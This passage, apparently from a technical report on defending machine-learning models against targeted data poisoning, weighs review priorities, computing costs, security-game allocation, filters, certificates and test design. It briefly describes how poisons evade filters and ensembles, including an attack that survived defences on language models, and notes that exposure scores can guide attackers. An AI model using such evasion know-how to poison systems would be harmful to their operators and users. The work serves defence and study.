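| Applications | Number | Chance of attack | Chance of success | Harm | Expected loss per application |
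|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loans | 500 | 0.1% | 90% | £2,000 | £1.80 |
| Business loans | 400 | 0.2% | 50% | £40,000 | £40 |
| Mortgages | 300 | 0.02% | 30% | £100,000 | £6 |

If the bank chooses applications by exposure alone, it reviews 400 personal loans and saves £576 a month. If it chooses by harm alone, it reviews all the mortgages and 100 business loans, and saves £4,640. Reviewing the 400 business loans saves £12,800, even though they are neither the most exposed applications nor the most harmful to get wrong.

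The chance of attack is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but a rough guess is often enough. Reviewing personal loans first would make sense only if an attack on them were more than 22 times as likely as the bank believes.

The time each review takes can also change the order. If a business loan takes an hour, a mortgage 45 minutes and a personal loan five minutes, an hour of staff time saves £32 on business loans, £17 on personal loans and £6 on mortgages. Business loans still come first, but personal loans move ahead of mortgages.

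Exposure scores are most useful within a group, where the harm and the motive for an attack are similar. Suppose attacks would succeed 80% of the time on half of the business loans and 20% of the time on the other half. If the bank could review only 200 loans, choosing at random would save £6,400 and choosing only from the more exposed half would save £10,240. The £3,840 difference is the most a ranking could add here, since a real score would put some loans in the wrong half.

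People are also better at this kind of review than at finding poisons in training data. Annotators missed most clean-label poisons because the images looked ordinary and had correct labels. The target looks ordinary too, but the model mislabels it, and a reviewer can easily see that a plane isn't a bird. The right answer is less obvious for a loan application or a suspicious program, so review takes longer and catches fewer errors.

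### Computing time

The next table compares the computing time for several of the methods, each run on one graphics card. The cards range from an old K80 to a much faster RTX 4090, so small differences may only reflect the hardware.

| Task | Time | Card |
|---|---|---|
| EPA: 100 clean training runs | Up to 167 hours | RTX 4090 |
| Poisoning distance for 10,000 samples, one model | 3.6 hours | RTX 4090 |
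| Poisoning distance for 10,000 samples, eight models | 29 hours | RTX 4090 |
| Minimum budget $\tau$ for 10,000 samples | 83 hours | RTX 4090 |
| One SAGE pass over 50,000 training images | 4 minutes, after 30 minutes of one-off training | RTX A5000 |
| One Deep k-NN pass over the training set | 4 minutes | K80 |
| Influence tracing for 100 watched images | 58 hours | K80 |

The first four rows follow from the times Xu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. The EPA figure is an upper limit, based on their longest time for training a network from scratch.

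A faster training recipe could make EPA much quicker to run. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks in 16 seconds each on A100 GPUs. At that rate, 100 runs would take about 27 minutes. Nobody has checked whether such short runs would rank samples in the same order.

EPA scores every sample in the same training runs, so its computing time hardly depends on how many samples the defender wants to rank. The computing time for poisoning distance and $\tau$ grows with each sample. For a short list of 500 samples, poisoning distance on eight models would take about an hour and a half, and $\tau$ about four hours. Both depend on the model's weights, so the defender has to calculate them again after retraining.

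Tracing time varies more with the type of model. At the rates Hammoudeh and Lowd report for samples examined together, tracing 100 speech recordings would take about 14 hours. Tracing 100 film reviews with their larger language model would take about ten days, unless the defender traced only the most suspicious ones in full.

A voting ensemble needs extra computing time for every prediction. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet tests, an ensemble of 16 models took nearly six times as long as a single network to classify images. At that rate, a million predictions would take 26 minutes instead of four and a half. With smaller batches of images, the ensemble was eight times slower.

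A defender can limit both this overhead and the loss of accuracy to the protected set by using the ensemble only to check predictions there and sending a person any it can't certify. The ordinary model can make all other predictions. This requires training both, which in Wang and Feizi's tests would have taken 8.2 hours in total instead of 5.3.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, train one ordinary network instead of an ensemble. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each weight, chosen so that no permitted poisoning could push the weight outside them. At each training step, they calculate the widest range of updates the attacker could cause and adjust the limits to match. They can certify a prediction if it is the same for every set of weights within the limits.

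For example, suppose a model approves an applicant when $w \times 2$ is positive, and poisoning can move the weight $w$ only between 0.4 and 0.7. The score is then between 0.8 and 1.4, so no attack can change the approval. In practice the limits can be much too wide, because the method assumes the worst case for each weight separately, and a single set of poisons is unlikely to produce the worst case for every weight. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the defender must also cap the effect of each example on training.

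For small models, staff time is likely to cost more than computing. If reviewing each business loan takes an hour, the bank's 400 monthly reviews take 400 hours, while even the slowest way of calculating EPA takes a week on one card. The balance is different for a large language model, which a defender can't afford to train 100 times.

### When the attacker can choose another target

An applicant who poisons a bank's data to get their own loan approved can't switch targets. If the bank reviews that application, the attack fails and nobody else is at greater risk. But an attacker who wants to embarrass the bank may settle for any wrong decision, and will look for an application that the bank doesn't review.

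Researchers study this problem as a *security game*. In the version that *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes, a defender has limited resources for covering a set of targets, such as air marshals to put on flights. The defender first commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker sees those probabilities before choosing one. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) gives the attacker's expected payoff from target $i$ as

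$$q_i \, U^c(i) + (1 - q_i)\, U^u(i)$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the defender covers the target, and $U^c(i)$ and $U^u(i)$ are the attacker's payoffs when it is covered and uncovered.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between three loan applications, and the bank can review only one. A review always stops the attack; otherwise, the bank loses whatever the attacker gains. An attack on application A succeeds 90% of the time and pays £10,000, so it is worth £9,000 on average without a review. An attack on B succeeds 50% of the time and pays £12,000, so it is worth £6,000. An attack on C succeeds 30% of the time and pays £10,000, so it is worth £3,000.

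If the bank always reviews A, the most exposed application, the attacker chooses B and gains £6,000 on average. The bank does better by choosing at random, reviewing A 60% of the time and B 40%. An attack on A is then worth 0.4 × £9,000, or £3,600, and an attack on B is worth 0.6 × £6,000, which is also £3,600. Moving reviews from one to the other would make the one reviewed less often more attractive to the attacker. An attack on C is worth less than either, so the bank should leave C unreviewed.

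| Reviews available | Chance of reviewing A | B | C | Attacker's best average gain | Gain if the bank always reviews the same applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| One | 60% | 40% | 0% | £3,600 | £6,000 |
| Two | 82% | 73% | 45% | £1,640 | £3,000 |

Random reviews work well against poisoning because the attacker has to choose a target before the model is trained and can't know which applications the bank will later review. They work less well when a model classifies the same item every day. Some wrong answers will get through before the first review, which should reveal the error.

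The best plan against an attacker who can choose any target can be a bad one against an attacker with a fixed target. With one review, an attacker who cares only about C faces no check. If more than about 55% of likely attackers cared only about C and the rest were free to choose, the bank should move some of its reviews to C.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, found that leaving a location undefended can be optimal in a more general game, where the defender doesn't know what the attacker values. They also found that a defender sometimes does better to leave a location more vulnerable than necessary, even if reducing its risk would cost nothing, because strengthening one location makes attacks elsewhere more likely. An attacker who wants publicity might settle for getting a photograph of a cat mislabelled, and protecting that photograph could lead them to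 target a medical scan instead.

*Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* describes how a defender can deflect an attack towards a less important target, as well as protect targets and deter attackers. But deflection is risky if the defender has guessed wrongly what the attacker wants.

### Filters and the attacker's choice of target

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) compares guarding individual sites with spending on border defence or intelligence, which protect every site if they succeed. Filtering the training data is like border defence because the attacker can't avoid it by choosing another target.

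Suppose a filter halves the attacker's chance of success against each of the three applications. With the filter, the attacker's best average gain falls from £9,000 to £4,500 if there are no reviews, and to £1,800 if there is one random review. One review alone would reduce the gain more than the filter alone, but only because there are so few applications. With 100 applications like A, one review would lower the attacker's best average gain from £9,000 to £8,910, while the filter would still halve it.

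In practice, filters are unlikely to protect all targets equally. Filtering helps least for samples that take very little poison to attack, so an attacker who can choose among targets has more reason to pick those samples once the defender has filtered the data.

A filter can also fail almost completely. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested an attack on malware detectors that uses valid Windows programs as poison. The defences included filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class and a voting ensemble of five models. With most combinations of detector and defence, the attack succeeded about as often as it did without a defence. The ensemble's weak performance is unsurprising, because five models can never certify a prediction against more than two changes to the training data.

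*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack on language models that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper suggests auditing the trained model as well. Checking a protected set of predictions would be one way to do that.

An attacker who knows how strict a filter is can place poisoned samples just inside its limit. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) treats the choice of limit as a game in which the defender varies the filter's strictness at random.

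### Could protecting some samples expose others?

Reviewing a prediction doesn't change the model, so it can't make another sample easier to poison. Removing or replacing training data might make other samples easier to poison, and privacy research gives a reason to check whether it does.

Carlini and colleagues studied *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether an example was in a model's training set. The attack works best on unusual examples, which a model tends to memorise. The researchers scored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for vulnerability by training 200,000 networks on random halves of the data. They then removed the 5,000 most vulnerable images, trained new networks and ran the attack on the remaining images.

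Carlini and colleagues set the attack to misidentify only 0.01% of non-members as members. At this setting, it originally identified 1.5% of all members but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less vulnerable images. Removing the other 5,000 should therefore have cut the success rate to 0.1%. Instead the rate was 0.6%, because some images that had been safe were now vulnerable. They call this the *privacy onion effect*, since removing one layer of vulnerable examples exposes another.

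In a support vector machine, for example, the boundary depends on the training points closest to it, so it can leak information about them. If the defender deletes those points and retrains, the next-closest points determine the boundary and become vulnerable in turn.

Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. When the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 unrelated ones that had random labels, the remaining images were still more vulnerable than expected, so the deletions hadn't simply freed the network to memorise other images.

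The effect was mostly local. For ten of the images whose vulnerability rose the most, deleting 25 well-chosen training images caused more than half of the increase. An attacker could exploit this by asking for particular examples to be deleted. For ten images that were almost completely safe at first, deleting 25 chosen examples raised the attack's average advantage over guessing from 2 percentage points to 14.

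The analogy with poisoning is loose, because membership inference reveals facts about training examples, while targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a new input. Nobody appears to have looked for an onion effect in poisoning, but one is plausible. Rose and colleagues found that groups were harder to poison when other data held the decision boundary in place around them, so deleting training data to protect one sample may make its neighbours easier to poison.

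The simplest way to find out is to score the samples, apply the protection, retrain and score them again. If the effect is local in poisoning too, the first samples to check are those most similar to the deleted data.

### Publishing exposure scores

Exposure scores can also help an attacker choose a target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the added risk limited. They argue that attackers could always find easy targets by trying many attacks, so the scores only save computing time.

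Calculating poisoning distances still takes far less time than trying an attack on every target. CIFAR-10 has 90,000 combinations of test image and wrong label. Trying gradient matching once on each could take up to 150,000 hours, or 17 years, on one graphics card, while calculating all the poisoning distances on one model takes 3.6 hours. An attacker who can poison 1% of the data gains little from knowing the distances because most targets are easy anyway. The distances are more useful to an attacker who can plant only a few dozen examples.

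Publishing a scoring method is less risky than publishing the scores for a particular model. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate poisoning distances, so keeping the scores secret achieves little if the developer has released the model openly. But if a bank keeps its model private, publishing the scores would give attackers information they couldn't easily get themselves.

Protecting a sample can also reveal that it is exposed. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes a defender who knows which sites are vulnerable and an attacker who doesn't. Extra protection reduces the damage from an attack on a vulnerable site, but it may also signal that the site is vulnerable. Choosing which samples to protect by expected loss makes it harder for the attacker to infer which ones are exposed, since a sample may be protected only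 because a mistake on it would do serious harm.

Keeping the protection secret may not help. Bier and colleagues found that the defender in their game prefers a public allocation to a secret one. The bank in the earlier example can announce that it reviews A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, because it chose those percentages assuming that the attacker would know them. It only has to keep each random choice secret until the model has made its prediction. An attacker who sees a fixed list, however, knows exactly which applications to avoid.

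### Testing selective protection

Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the protections they recommend work better when the defender chooses samples by exposure, and nobody appears to have done so since. The closest experiments are on recommender systems, where VAT varies protection by user, but its main results combine all users.

Averaging the attack success rate over protected and unprotected samples would be misleading. Suppose a defender protects 5% of samples, and the success rate on them falls from 90% to 10%. The average over all samples falls by only four percentage points, which makes the defence look almost useless. Testing only the protected samples would make it look excellent, even though the other 95% were no safer than before. A fair test has to report the success rates for protected and unprotected samples separately, along with the expected loss when the attacker knows which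 samples are protected and chooses the most profitable target.

The attacker in the test should also know how the defender calculates the scores and checks the predictions. *TraceGuard* points out that attackers can often suppress whatever feature a detector looks for while keeping the poison's harmful effect. If the defence compares several models' predictions, for example, the attacker should be free to design poison that fools all of them.

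To measure how much the exposure ranking helps, the test should use the same budget to protect a random set of samples and a set chosen only by harm. If exposure scores don't do better than these two selections, the defender can skip calculating them.

The amount of poison should also vary, from 1% of the training set down to the amounts a filter typically misses. For linear models, it should go as low as a few examples, because of targets like the handwritten 0 that Gupta and colleagues found.

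The test also needs many different targets. If the true success rate is around 10%, measuring it to within about five percentage points takes roughly 140 targets in each group. Repeating the same attack on a few targets isn't enough, because success varies so much between samples. Running one gradient-matching attack on each of 140 protected and 140 unprotected targets would take up to 19 days on one card, so a single round is feasible for a small research group.

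The results should include accuracy on ordinary inputs, computing time, staff hours, and the number of correct predictions that the defence sent for review. If the protection changes the model, testers should also attack some previously safe samples again, in case they have become easier to poison.

### The approaches compared

A defender can combine the approaches in this table, for example by filtering the data, certifying the protected predictions and sending uncertain ones to a person.

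| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Minutes of computing for the faster filters, some good training data, and expert time if the filter needs confirmed examples | Every possible target, but targets that need very little poison may remain exposed | Lower success rates in tests against known attacks, with no proof for new ones |
| Certificates from a voting ensemble | Many models to train and query, and a large loss of accuracy on difficult tasks | Any input, but only a clear majority in the vote gives a useful certificate | Proof that a prediction won't change if the attacker made no more than a stated number of changes, though it may be wrong |
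| Target tracing | Minutes to hours of computing per sample, plus retraining | Samples that the defender examines, if the poisons have an unusually strong influence | The examined target loses the attacker's label, but its new label may be wrong and other targets may remain |
| Selective protection | Computing time for the scores, plus staff time or certification for each protected sample | Only the protected set, and a flexible attacker can choose a target outside it | Depends on the protection: a reviewer can correct a wrong answer but may make mistakes, and a certificate proves only what its method allows |
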